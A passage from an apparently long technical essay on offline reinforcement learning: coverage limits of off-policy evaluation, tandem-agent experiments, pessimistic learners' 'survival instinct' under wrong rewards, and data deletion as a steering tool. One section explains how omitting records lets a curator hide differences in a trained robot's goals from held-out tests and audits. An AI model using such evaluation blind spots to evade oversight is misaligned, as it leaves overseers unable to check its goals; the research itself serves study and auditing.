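Part of this difficulty comes from the method. Jiang and Xie describe an environment with one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. The log again contains randomly chosen actions. Importance sampling treats each sequence of twenty actions separately, so it still needs about a million trips. But 1,000 trips contain 20,000 steps, about 10,000 of them with each action. To evaluate a policy that always takes the first action, a tester can average the reward over the steps with that action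 and multiply by 20. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 20. The coverage coefficient here is 2, which replaces 2²⁰.

This shortcut works only if the state includes everything relevant to what happens next. If the robot's logs omit its battery level, the tester can use the whole history of the trip as the state. But histories rarely repeat, and Jiang and Xie point out that the coverage ratio then becomes the importance weight again, including its exponential term. A chatbot's conversations raise the same difficulty when the state is all the text so far, because different conversations never reach the same state.

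A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It starts with a fitted model's forecast and adds a reweighted correction for the model's errors on the log. In Rawat's engine problem with ten decisions, its typical error is 0.36, compared with 4.96 for plain importance sampling. But the correction applies only to recorded actions, so it can't fix a forecast about an action that isn't in the log.

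### Two worlds with the same log

No estimator can do better for actions that were never recorded. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the new policy crosses the lawn on one trip in ten, although the operator never crossed it. The recorded data would be the same whether those trips returned 0 or 1, so the data leave a range of 0.1 in the policy's possible average return.

| | Share of the policy's trips | Return in world 1 | Return in world 2 |
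|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel and brick | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lawn | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Value of the policy | | 0.72 | 0.82 |

As with the two unpressed buttons, the log would look the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only the log must give the same answers in both. An answer of 0.77 is off by 0.05 in each world, and any other answer is off by more in one of them. A million more trips would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about the lawn.

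Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, cover the general case for single decisions. They split a policy's value into a part that the data determine and a part that the data leave unknown. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the policy takes actions outside the data's support with probability p, the unknown part can be anything from 0 to p, so the data determine the policy's value only to within a range of width p. Importance sampling counts the missing outcomes as zero and therefore gives the lowest value in that range.

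The argument also holds for longer trips if p is the chance of leaving the support at some point during the trip. The band is somewhat narrower if part of the return comes before the departure. Even a policy with a 1% chance of leaving at each step leaves on 63% of hundred-step trips. A policy that always leaves at the first step could be worth anything from 0 to 1.

Further assumptions can narrow the band. Khan and colleagues assume a limit on how much the average outcome changes between similar situations. Suppose the operator did cross the lawn, but only on days with less than 5 mm of rain, and the average return was 0.7 on days with close to 5 mm. If each extra millimetre can change the average return by at most 0.02, the average return after 10 mm must be between 0.6 and 0.8. Logs from drier days can't confirm the 0.02 limit, because the lawn might turn to mud at 8 mm. Khan and colleagues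 therefore suggest varying the limit to see how much the conclusion depends on it. A fitted value model also makes an assumption about the unlogged cases, but it returns a single number, so a reader may not realise that there was a band of possible values.

One can also change the policy under test so that it stays within the support, for instance by sending every lawn trip along the brick walk. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on off-policy evaluation, points out that this no longer evaluates the original policy.

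### Choosing between trained policies

Companies usually train several versions of a system and keep the best. Suppose robot A never leaves the support and has a value of 0.78, while robot B is the lawn-crosser above, with a value between 0.72 and 0.82. We can't tell from the log which is better. A cautious tester who ranks them by their lowest possible value will pick A. This is pessimism applied to selection, and it favours recorded behaviour even if the training algorithm did not.

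Single-policy coverage can be enough for a learner that has to find one good policy, but a tester ranking several candidates needs coverage of each one. Rawat simulated this with six pricing policies and 500 logged runs, and measured the correlation between the estimated and true rankings, averaged over ten repetitions. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and a negative correlation means that better policies tended to look worse.

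| Source of the log | Fitted value model | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pricing rule | −0.33 | −0.65 | −0.17 |
| Random discounts | −0.04 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Mixture of past policies | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.42 |

The model fitted to the existing rule's log estimated that rule's value at about 3.64 and the value of never discounting at about 3.42. The true values were 3.61 and 3.95. Never discounting, the best candidate, looked worse than the existing rule because it led customers into situations that seldom appeared in the log.

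A tester can choose the wrong value function even when the data has good coverage. Suppose the tester has two candidates, one of them exactly right, and prefers the one whose estimates are more consistent from one step to the next. The robot moves from a junction to room A or room B with equal probability. Room A gives a reward of 1, and room B gives 0.

| | Junction | Room A | Room B | Average squared mismatch per trip |
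|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong function | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The wrong function scores better no matter how many trips the log contains. The correct function's whole penalty comes from the junction, where it can't predict which room will be picked at random. Jiang and Xie explain that a tester could remove this penalty by drawing two independent next steps from the same situation. A simulator allows this, but a log in which situations seldom repeat does not. Other methods avoid the problem by adding assumptions, and they may have their own settings that the tester can't tune from the log.

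### How an omission removes its own evidence

One condition for quiet control was that checks drawn from the same data do not reveal the change. The band of width p shows why this can happen. If the full log contains no lawn crossings, neither does the tenth that the company holds back for testing. The held-back data is also likely to miss rare events. Something that happens on one trip in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000 held-back trips.

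Off-policy evaluation can't distinguish the three robots from the first campus either. They act alike in every logged situation, so their importance weights are the same on every trip, and so are their estimated values. A curator who left out the trips that would have distinguished their goals can therefore hide the difference without tampering with the test.

A pessimistic robot can do even better on such a test. If it never leaves the support, p is zero, and its score from the log can be accurate and perhaps excellent. But the log can't be used to score a robot that takes the underpass, and without that score nobody can tell how much the pessimistic robot loses by avoiding it.

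An auditor who can query the trained policy can still compare its action probabilities with the log and find situations in which it favours an unrecorded action. This shows where the log lacks data, but not what the unrecorded action would lead to. The check also works only for situations that appear in the log. The library at the second site appears nowhere in the first campus's logs, so an auditor with only those logs has no reason to query the policy about the library's flower beds.

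### Ways to obtain the missing evidence

A company can choose some actions at random while it collects the log. Jiang and Xie note that systems making one-step decisions often include a small amount of uniform exploration for this purpose. If the company picks among four paths at random on 5% of trips, each path has at least a 1.25% chance of being chosen, so no one-step weight exceeds 80. Recording about 100 lawn crossings this way would take up to 8,000 trips, and the crossings could damage the beds. Khan and colleagues warn that fully random logging can be unethical or too expensive when some actions are dangerous.

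Random action can also leave a policy poorly tested. In Rawat's pricing simulation, estimates from a log of random discounts ranked the policies no better than chance, even though the log contained every action. A run of random choices seldom resembles a policy that keeps taking the same action. The 500 runs gave about as much information about the policy of never discounting as 1.5 direct trials would have. The tester also needs the logged probability of each action to compute exact weights.

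Fresh interaction does not need the weights. If the company runs the trained robot for 1,000 trips, its average return is within 0.043 of the true value with 95% confidence, as with the photographs, however many steps each trip has. But any harm the robot does on those trips is real. Rawat reports that an under-trained bidding agent can lose millions within hours, and that legal limits kept the retailer Tmall from testing different prices on different customers at the same time.

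The remaining option is to build the test from another source, such as a different operator's logs or a second site. In Rawat's simulation, using a mixture of past policies raised the fitted value model's ranking correlation from −0.33 to 0.70, which suggests how much variety can help, at least for that model. But new records cost money, and a low score at a second site may reflect steeper hills rather than a different goal. The new source must also differ in the respect that matters. Two operators who follow the same company manual may both keep to the gravel, and a tester who has never thought about flower beds may well choose a site without any.

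## Experiments on agents that learn from another agent's data

Researchers have trained pairs of agents on the same data, with only one agent in each pair choosing the actions. They did this to find out how a neural network's value estimates for actions missing from the data affect an agent's behaviour.

### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates of actions that are rare or missing in the data. The error can enter through the update rule of Q-learning, a standard method for learning value estimates. For each record of a situation s, an action a, a reward r and a next situation s′, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) toward the target

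r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The record supplies r and s′, but the maximum covers every action available in s′, including actions that nobody took there. The network estimates the values of those actions by generalising from other records.

Such numbers can lead to overestimates even if they are right on average. Suppose four actions in s′ each have a true value of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The largest estimate is 12 unless all four are low, which happens one time in 16, so the maximum averages 11.75. The update passes this excess back to the previous situation, where another maximum adds to it. If every step adds 1.75 and γ is 0.9, the overestimate grows to 0.9 × 1.75 / (1 − 0.9) = 15.75, which is more than the true value itself.

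An agent that collects its own data tends to correct an overestimated action value, because it tries the action, receives less reward than it predicted, and lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the error may even help such an agent explore. An agent that learns from a fixed log can't try the action, so the overestimate stays.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as joint forces. One learner received a million varied steps that another agent had recorded while acting with a lot of random noise. A second learner trained alongside another agent on the same growing record. A third received a million steps from a trained expert. Each did much worse than the agent that had collected its data. The third learner overrated actions that the expert never took, so it soon chose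 them, and its estimates then diverged. An algorithm that copied the expert did well on the same records, so they contained enough information to learn to hop. The remedy they proposed restricts the learner to actions resembling the recorded ones, an approach similar to pessimism.

### Two agents with the same experience

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) developed the second of these set-ups into a general method. They modelled it on a 1963 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two kittens so that one walked and the other rode along. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the one that walked learned to use its sight properly.

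In the tandem experiment, an active agent plays an Atari video game and a passive agent learns from the records of that play. Both agents use the same network design and the same algorithm, Double DQN, and they train on identical batches in the same order. They differ only in their random starting weights. Double DQN estimates the value of each joystick action from the screen and takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random one. Training lasts 200 million steps per game, with regular tests in which each agent plays on its own.

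Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for their active partners. After 100 million steps, the two agents in a pair preferred different actions in more than 75% of the sampled situations, on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training. Both agents tended to give similar values to the action that the active agent usually took, but they agreed less about the other actions, whose values the data left largely undetermined.

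The 75% disagreement rate in the tandem experiment is less dramatic than it looks, because these games have between 3 and 18 actions, and two agents choosing at random would disagree 67% to 94% of the time. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports that even an ordinary DQN agent, learning from its own play, changes its preferred action in about 10% of situations after a single update. More than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates such a change would take, and their median answer was 1,000. Part of this churn occurs because the best and second-best actions have similar estimated values. Some of the disagreement in the tandem experiment is therefore probably between nearly equal actions, but the passive agents' low scores show that some of it affects performance.

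### What causes the gap

Ostrovski and colleagues then varied one part of the experiment at a time. They tested network width and depth on small control tasks and ran the other tests in this table on Atari games.

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It learns toward targets computed by the active agent | Overestimation disappears, but most of the gap in scores remains |
| The active agent takes more random actions | The gap shrinks substantially |
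| The game sometimes repeats the previous action | Little effect |
| It samples from a longer record | It falls behind more slowly |
| 10–20% of its data come from its own play | The gap shrinks substantially |
| 50% of its data come from its own play | The gap disappears |
| It makes more updates on the same data | It does worse |
| Both agents have wider networks | The gap tends to shrink |
| Both agents have deeper networks | The gap tends to grow |
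| It trains only its last layer and shares the other four with the active agent | The gap disappears |

The first change tests bootstrapping, or learning from one's own estimates. If compounding errors caused the failure, better targets should have fixed it. The better targets removed the overestimation, but the agent still played badly in all but the easiest games. An agent can choose badly even without wildly inflated values. If the best action is worth 10 and a bad one is worth 4, an agent that values the best action correctly will still choose the bad one if it estimates its value at 10.1.

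The effect of random actions suggests that the problem is how rarely alternatives appear in the data. Suppose an agent with four actions acts at random 1% of the time. Each of the three actions it doesn't prefer then makes up 0.25% of the records, so a given one appears in about one of every 12 batches of 32 records. Having the game repeat actions at random doesn't help, because the repeats don't add new choices to the data.

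More data of the same kind helped only somewhat, but Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that a larger dataset explains why an earlier study reported good results from offline training on Atari. That study used all 200 million steps of a run, while the standard tandem agent samples from the latest million.

In another test, the researchers trained the passive network to reproduce the active network's estimates for every action, including those missing from the records. The gap between the two networks shrank greatly, and in some games it closed. In those games at least, the passive network could represent a good policy but had lacked information about the alternative actions.

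In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) had the passive agent play 10% of the episodes and trained both agents on identical batches from the pooled data. The passive agent still did much worse across 55 Atari games. Ostrovski and colleagues had found that 10% helped considerably, so the amount of its own experience an agent needs evidently depends on the set-up. In terms of the coverage coefficient, the same batches cover the active agent's policy well and the passive agent's badly.

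### A good agent that decays on its own data

The forked tandem experiment rules out the possibility that a small difference between the tandem agents' starting weights grew into a large one. Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent normally, copied it, and froze the original. The original kept playing without learning, and the copy trained on the records of that play, so the copy started with exactly the policy that generated its data. Its score still collapsed in all but the easiest games. When they froze the last million records instead, the collapse was slower, probably because those records came from many successive versions of the agent and so contained more alternatives.

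They also trained the copy on an easier task, predicting the total reward that followed each recorded action. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no maximum or bootstrapping in training. The copy's prediction error on the original's play fell as expected, but when the copy played by choosing the action with the highest prediction, its score collapsed as badly as before. Its predictions had become accurate for what the original did and unreliable for everything else, and choosing an action meant comparing both kinds of prediction.

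A company that checked this copy only against held-back records would have seen it improve.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless strong regularization or some other built-in bias stabilizes it. Schaul and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If one update on 32 records can change the preferred action in a tenth of all situations, some of those changes will be bad, and an agent that never acts on them gets no data to reverse them.

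### Agents that learn a model of the world

An agent could instead train a world model, a network that predicts the next situation and reward for a given action, and practise using its predictions. This would let the agent judge actions it has never tried. Another agent's records might seem good enough to train the model, since the laws of motion don't depend on which agent is acting.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, compared three types of agent on 31 tasks in about 2,000 runs, using the DreamerV3 algorithm. The active agent collected its own data. The tandem agent trained on the same batches in the same order, and the passive agent could sample from the active agent's complete record from the start. The tandem and passive agents usually did worse than the active agent, although the passive agent sometimes learned faster early on because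 it had successful runs to learn from immediately.

Only the active agent solved a task that involved moving a ball through a maze. Chen, Shi and colleagues counted how often the training record included each place along an agent's final route. The median was 650 visits for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. The offline agents had entered unfamiliar parts of the maze, where their world models were poor. At one point the passive agent's model placed the ball near the goal when it was far away. In other tasks too, offline agents predicted high rewards for runs that earned little.

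To separate the model from the policy, the researchers gave a tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step. This nearly closed the gap between the two agents in a hopping task but left a large gap in a task with a four-legged robot. A policy can learn to exploit errors in even a good model, and the active agent's data correct the errors that its own policy runs into.

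Restricting the data to the later, more expert half of the active agent's record made the passive agent worse. Chen, Shi and colleagues tested several remedies:

- Data from an agent that sought out situations its model predicted poorly closed most of the gap, but on two hard tasks they contained too little useful behaviour, and all the agents scored low. Rewarding a mixture of exploration and success worked better there, though the best mixture varied by task.
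- Adding 10% of the passive agent's own experience generally restored its performance. Adding 1% made training erratic in some tasks, occasionally leaving the agent worse off than with none.
- An adaptive schedule added the agent's own experience only when its model's error on its own runs exceeded 1.35 times the error on recorded runs. This took 5.67% on average, from nothing in two tasks to 20% in another.

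The last figure excludes the steps used to test the agent. The agent played four test episodes every 5,000 steps, or 800 episodes over a million-step run. At 500 steps per episode, that is 400,000 steps of real interaction to decide when to add about 57,000. Testing less often would reduce this number.

Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, found that video models trained on successful robot demonstrations tend to ignore the commanded action and show an expert-like outcome instead. If the delivery robot's operator always steered around a flower bed, a model could predict every recorded trip correctly without using the steering command. Given a command to drive straight on, it might still show the robot going around. A model trained on 3,000 demonstrations plus 500 episodes chosen to reveal the effects of actions responded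 to commands for the robot's hand as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

Agents can still learn successfully from other people's records. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent, Dreamer 4, trained on 2,541 hours of human Minecraft play without interacting with the game. In hour-long test episodes, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. Practice inside its world model improved its results beyond those of imitation alone. A penalty kept its policy near the recorded behaviour, so the result is compatible with the conjecture about instability.

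Hafner and colleagues also show that a network can make good guesses about actions its data doesn't record. They gave their model video of all three of Minecraft's dimensions, but the players' commands for only one. In the other two, the model still achieved about three-quarters of the improvement in prediction that a full set of commands would have brought. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) finds that performance in offline learning often depends less on the value estimates than on how the algorithm turns them into a policy and how well that policy generalises.

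### Estimation errors and values

The passive agents chose differently from their partners, but this is weak evidence that they valued different things. Both agents in a pair trained on the same rewards but learned different estimates of which actions would earn them. Suppose a delivery robot avoids a brick walk because it expects to lose 190 points there, when the true loss is 90. If it starts using the walk after a few trips change its estimate, it was mistaken about the bricks. If it learned the true loss and still avoided the walk, even though the walk was now its best-scoring route, that would be better evidence of a changed value. The Atari agents seem closer to the first case, since the gap between them and their partners disappeared when half their data came from their own play.

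A passive agent whose training has stopped will keep making the same mistakes, and an observer could call this stable tendency a preference. To count as a value, the tendency must also show in new situations, for instance as a general reluctance to take risks. The tandem experiments did not test this, because they measured scores and preferred actions only within the game each agent had trained on.

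The experiments also support the earlier point that leaving actions out of the data gives a curator less control than pessimism does. The tandem agents had identical data but ranked the untried actions differently because their starting weights differed. Expert demonstrations bias learners toward expert-like predictions, which might make their estimates for untried actions more consistent.

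## Experiments on agents trained with the wrong rewards

Both agents in a tandem pair learned from the correct reward. Li and colleagues kept the recorded situations and actions but replaced the rewards with wrong ones. If an agent trained this way still does the intended task, it can't have learned the task from the rewards.

The researchers made three versions of each dataset with wrong rewards. The first gave every step a reward of zero, and the second gave each step a random reward between 0 and 1. The third reversed the sign of the true reward, so the agent was penalized for doing what the designers had wanted. Fifteen of the datasets came from D4RL, a standard collection in which simulated robots hop, walk or run, and fifteen came from Meta-World, in which a robot arm handles objects.

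Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts the next action from the recent past and a target total reward, and has no built-in pessimism.

### Results with wrong rewards

The next table gives ATAC's scores on seven of the D4RL datasets, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "replay" data from the many versions of a policy during its training. "Medium-expert" data mix medium and expert runs.

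| Dataset | Average in the data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
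| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

In the first row, Hopper's true reward is for staying upright and moving forward, with a small penalty for effort. The negated version penalizes the robot for every step it stays up, yet the agent trained on it scored 91.5, higher than the agent trained on the true reward. The agent trained on the negated reward also stayed up for an average of 998 out of a possible 1,000 steps, while the runs in the data averaged 457. Imitation can't explain this, since an agent that only copied the data scored 53.3.

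Results were similar on some robot arm tasks. Li and colleagues tested each agent on 50 target positions that did not appear in its data. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the negated reward, compared with 58% for imitation. But on drawer opening, ATAC's success rate fell from 72% with the true reward to 35% with zero reward, and imitation beat both with 88%.

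For hopper and walker2d, Li and colleagues deleted the last step of each run that ended in a fall, but only from the datasets with wrong rewards, which complicates the comparison with the true reward. To check the effect of the deletion, they also trained on the true reward with the same steps deleted. ATAC scored 88.1 in this check on the medium hopper data, so its result holds up. On the medium walker2d data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones. But it scored 2.1 with the true reward and those steps deleted, so the deletion alone was enough to make it fail.

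Li and colleagues also used the true reward to tune every algorithm except the decision transformer. They tried up to four settings on each dataset and each version of the reward, and kept the one that scored best on the true reward. Someone without the true reward couldn't have made that choice.

### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a five-by-five grid world where an agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for any other move. The data contain 100 identical episodes that reach the key and 400 identical episodes that touch the lava. The recording stops when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until the 20 steps run out.

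An imitator takes the most common action in each situation, so it enters the lava, as in the 400 episodes, and scores −1.19. A pessimistic algorithm called PEVI scores 0.92, the best possible result, whether it is trained with the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

PEVI subtracts β/√n from the value of an action recorded n times, where β sets the strength of the pessimism. It gives an action with no records a floor value below anything the agent could earn in the remaining steps. Suppose β is 1 and the lava comes after five moves. With zero reward, the penalties for those moves total about 5 × 1/√400 = 0.25. The records then stop with 15 steps left, where the floor value is −16. The penalties on the route to the key total at most 20 × 1/√100 = 2, and its records continue to the end.

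| Reward given | Value of the lava route | Value of the key route |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.25 − 16 = −16.25 | At least −2 |
| Negated | 1.04 − 0.25 − 17 = −16.21 | At least −3 |

In the second row, the agent earns a point for touching lava and loses one for taking the key, and the floor is one point lower. The agent still avoids lava because the recording stops there, and these points don't come close to making up for the missing records.

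The same reasoning applies to the hopper. If it loses 3 points a step under the negated reward, with a discount factor of 0.99, hopping forever is worth −3/0.01 = −300. Falling after 20 steps loses about 55 points up to the fall, and the value of what follows depends on the data. ATAC's value estimates can go as low as twice the worst possible total, here −600. If the estimate for the unrecorded aftermath of a fall drops that low, falling is worth about −55 − 0.82 × 600 = −547, so the hopper does better to keep hopping. If the falls had stayed in the data as the ends of episodes, with no penalty afterwards, falling would have been worth −55, far better than hopping forever. This is why Li and colleagues deleted them, and keeping the robot upright required both that edit and a pessimistic algorithm.

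### What the theorem says

Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. The name is a metaphor, since nothing in the algorithm represents survival. Their theorem describes the tendency as a constrained optimization problem. Let G(π) be the total discounted reward that a policy π would earn under the reward in the data, right or wrong. Let X(π) be the discounted number of steps that π spends outside the support. A sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

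maximize G(π) subject to X(π) = 0

although nobody programmed the constraint.

The proof uses a property that Li and colleagues establish for ATAC, PSPI and several other pessimistic algorithms. The data fix the reward only for recorded pairs. Such an algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every way of filling in the other rewards, down to some very low limit. One way of filling them in is to subtract a large number λ for each step outside the support. Let π̂ be the learned policy, π† the best policy that stays inside, and η a small error that shrinks with more data. Then

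G(π̂) − λX(π̂) ≥ G(π†) − η

because π† never pays the penalty. Rearranging gives

X(π̂) ≤ (G(π̂) − G(π†) + η) / λ

If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, G can differ between two policies by at most 200. With λ = 20,000, the learned policy therefore spends at most about 200/20,000 = 0.01 discounted steps outside the support. The formal proof treats the numerator more carefully but uses the same idea, that a large enough penalty outside the data's range outweighs any reward available inside it.

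The reward still affects which policy the learner adopts among those that stay within the data, and this matters more when those policies differ more. If all of them do the intended task well, the learner will too, whatever its reward. The guarantee also assumes that the data cover the best policy. It doesn't account for the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data, which Li and colleagues list among its limitations.

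### Positive data bias

Li and colleagues call the helpful property of the data positive bias, and define it for a set of possible wrong rewards. The data are 1/ε-positively biased if, for each of these rewards, every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem falls short of the best possible true return by at most ε, plus an allowance for how approximate its solution is. A smaller ε means a stronger bias, and the bias is treated as infinite when ε = 0.

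Data from an optimal policy have an infinite positive bias, because following that policy is the only way to stay within the data. Mediocre data can also have a strong bias if the bad runs were cut short. In the medium hopper data, a run's score is almost proportional to its length, because a hopper stops earning reward once it falls. Expert data can lack the bias. If an expert takes a terrible action once in a thousand steps, the data include that action, and a wrong reward could lead the learner to take it every time, whereas an imitator would rarely take it.

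To measure the bias in practice, Li and colleagues train an agent on each of the three wrong rewards and compute

estimated bias = J* / (J* − J_worst)

where J* is an estimate of the best possible true return and J_worst is the lowest true return among the three agents. If J* is 100 and the worst agent earns 90, the estimate is 100/(100 − 90) = 10. A worst return of 50 gives 2, and the estimate is infinite if the worst agent matches or exceeds J*. With J* set to 100, ATAC's scores give about 11.8 for the medium hopper data and 1.7 for the medium-expert HalfCheetah data.

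A low estimate can reflect poor data more than a strong influence of the reward. On the medium HalfCheetah data, the estimate is also about 1.7, but even the true reward yields only 51.2 there. The result also changes with the algorithm, and three wrong rewards are a small sample of those the definition allows.

Anyone who has the data and a way to test agents can check how much the reward shaped a system's behaviour by training another agent on the same data with zero reward. If that agent behaves much like the finished system, the reward had little to do with the behaviour. Inspecting the reward function would not reveal this. Li and colleagues recommend routinely including such runs when testing offline algorithms, because an algorithm can score well on strongly biased data without using the reward.

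### Data that make the reward matter

The reward mattered much more when the data were diverse. On the hopper's replay data, ATAC scored 101.5 with the true reward and 48.1 with the negated one. Many versions of a learning policy had produced these data, so an agent could stay within them in many ways, some much better than others. The survival instinct still helped, since 48.1 is well above the 26.7 from imitation, but it wasn't enough to lead the agent to the best behavior.

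Episodes with HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, never end early. They last 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs, so a long episode is no sign of a good one. The medium-expert data include runs with scores from about 0 to nearly 100. On these data, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward but only 41 to 46 with the wrong ones, well below the 67.9 from imitation. On expert data, where staying close to the recorded runs already means running well, the wrong rewards again did little harm.

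The robot-arm results depended on a similar choice. Li and colleagues changed the Meta-World tasks so that success ended an episode with a marker that the learner treats as permanent, while a failed episode ran out of time. They note that without this change, every episode would last 500 steps and the data would generally have no positive bias.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested the three wrong rewards again on new Meta-World datasets in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They were studying methods that infer a reward from people's preferences. On D4RL, such a method can look successful even if the reward it infers is worthless, so they wanted data on which training with a wrong reward would fail. For their replay datasets, they trained agents with the true reward, stopped when the success rate was near 50%, and kept all the data recorded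 up to that point.

The two research groups share some tasks and one algorithm, IQL. These are its success rates:

| Task and source of data | True reward | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer opening, Li and colleagues | 93% | 84% | 52% |
| Drawer opening, Choi and colleagues | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| Box closing, Li and colleagues | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| Box closing, Choi and colleagues | 93% | 1% | 0% |

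The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the groups also scaled the rewards differently. But the gap is large and in the direction the theorem predicts. Li and colleagues' data came from a scripted expert, mostly with noise added, whereas Choi and colleagues' included a learner's early failures.

Later researchers have designed experiments to avoid the effect. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Choi and colleagues' datasets because an agent can't learn the tasks from random or constant rewards, and it cites the survival instinct as the reason this matters.

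### Deleting unsafe steps

If a pessimistic learner avoids whatever the data omit, a curator can make it avoid something by deleting records of it. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of tasks in which a simulated point or car has to press buttons, push objects, reach goals or drive in circles while avoiding hazards. They deleted every step that carried a safety cost and ran ATAC and PSPI unchanged on the rest, without giving either algorithm any information about costs.

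ATAC kept its total cost within the limit on nine of the 16 datasets, counting one where the cost was right at the limit, and PSPI did so on six. Li and colleagues compared these results with the best specialized safety algorithm for each dataset. Those algorithms had the full data and knew the costs, and they stayed within the limit on seven. The simple deletion therefore did about as well overall, though its agents often earned less reward.

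The method failed badly on the circle tasks, where ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. The specialized algorithms also did poorly on these tasks, but not as poorly. The method's guarantee requires that some safe policy can stay within the remaining data, and deleting steps doesn't create such a policy. Li and colleagues used three training runs per setting and call the results preliminary.

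They suggest using this where collecting bad examples would be unethical. For instance, a medical system could use records in which nobody was harmed to learn not to harm patients. Filtering a language model's training data is similar, but ordinary language-model training has no penalty for behavior outside the data.

Leaving harmless things out of the data works equally well, as with the delivery robot's underpass. Li and colleagues warn that when the data is biased against what the user wants, even the correct reward won't produce the right behaviour. They add that a learner can pick up gender or racial bias from its data this way, and that relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily correct it.

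The delivery robot shows why relabelling fails. Suppose its operator never delivered to one student residence, and the company later adds a 50-point bonus for each delivery there. The company applies the bonus by adding 50 points to every visit to the residence recorded in the log. The log has no such visits, so it stays the same, and a robot trained on it behaves as it did before. For the bonus to have an effect, the company would first have to send someone to the residence.

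### One dataset for many rewards

Other researchers have tried to collect data that make an agent's behaviour depend on the reward. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) used records of an agent moving between random places in an open maze. From these records and people's judgments of short clips, the researchers trained agents to circle in either direction, stay near the top, or trace a 2 or a Z. No recorded run showed any of these patterns in full. In two other mazes with the same kind of data, replacing the true reward with zeros cut the score sharply, from 134.6 to 34.5 in one.

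*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a general procedure called ExORL. An agent first explores without a task reward. Most of the exploration methods tested reward the agent for something else, such as reaching situations that a model predicts poorly or spreading its visits widely. The researchers then label each recorded step with the reward for whatever task they choose, and train a new agent on the labelled data. This is a practical counterpart of the reward-free exploration that theorists study, using neural networks instead of a manageable list of situations.

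Researchers collected a million exploratory steps with a simulated two-legged walker and labelled the same steps with rewards for standing, walking and running. Agents trained on this data nearly solved standing and walking and made reasonable progress on running. For comparison, the researchers trained agents on data from an agent that had been learning only to stand. Averaged over standing, walking, running and flipping, scores were 106% higher with the exploratory data.

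Plain TD3 usually performed best on exploratory data, ahead of three algorithms designed for offline learning, even though it has no protection against extrapolation error. Yarats and colleagues suggest that diverse data make this error less severe. An algorithm that doesn't keep the learner close to its data also gives whoever collects that data less control over the learner.

Exploration data also gave poor results on some tasks. Agents trained to run with the simulated cheetah performed well below the best known level, probably because the explorers seldom reached the fast, coordinated movements that running needs. On a reaching task with a robot arm, random actions produced better data than any of the exploration methods, which had sent the arm to useless positions outside its workspace. Exploration data vary only in the ways the explorer sought, so in a large space they can miss the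 behaviour somebody later wants.

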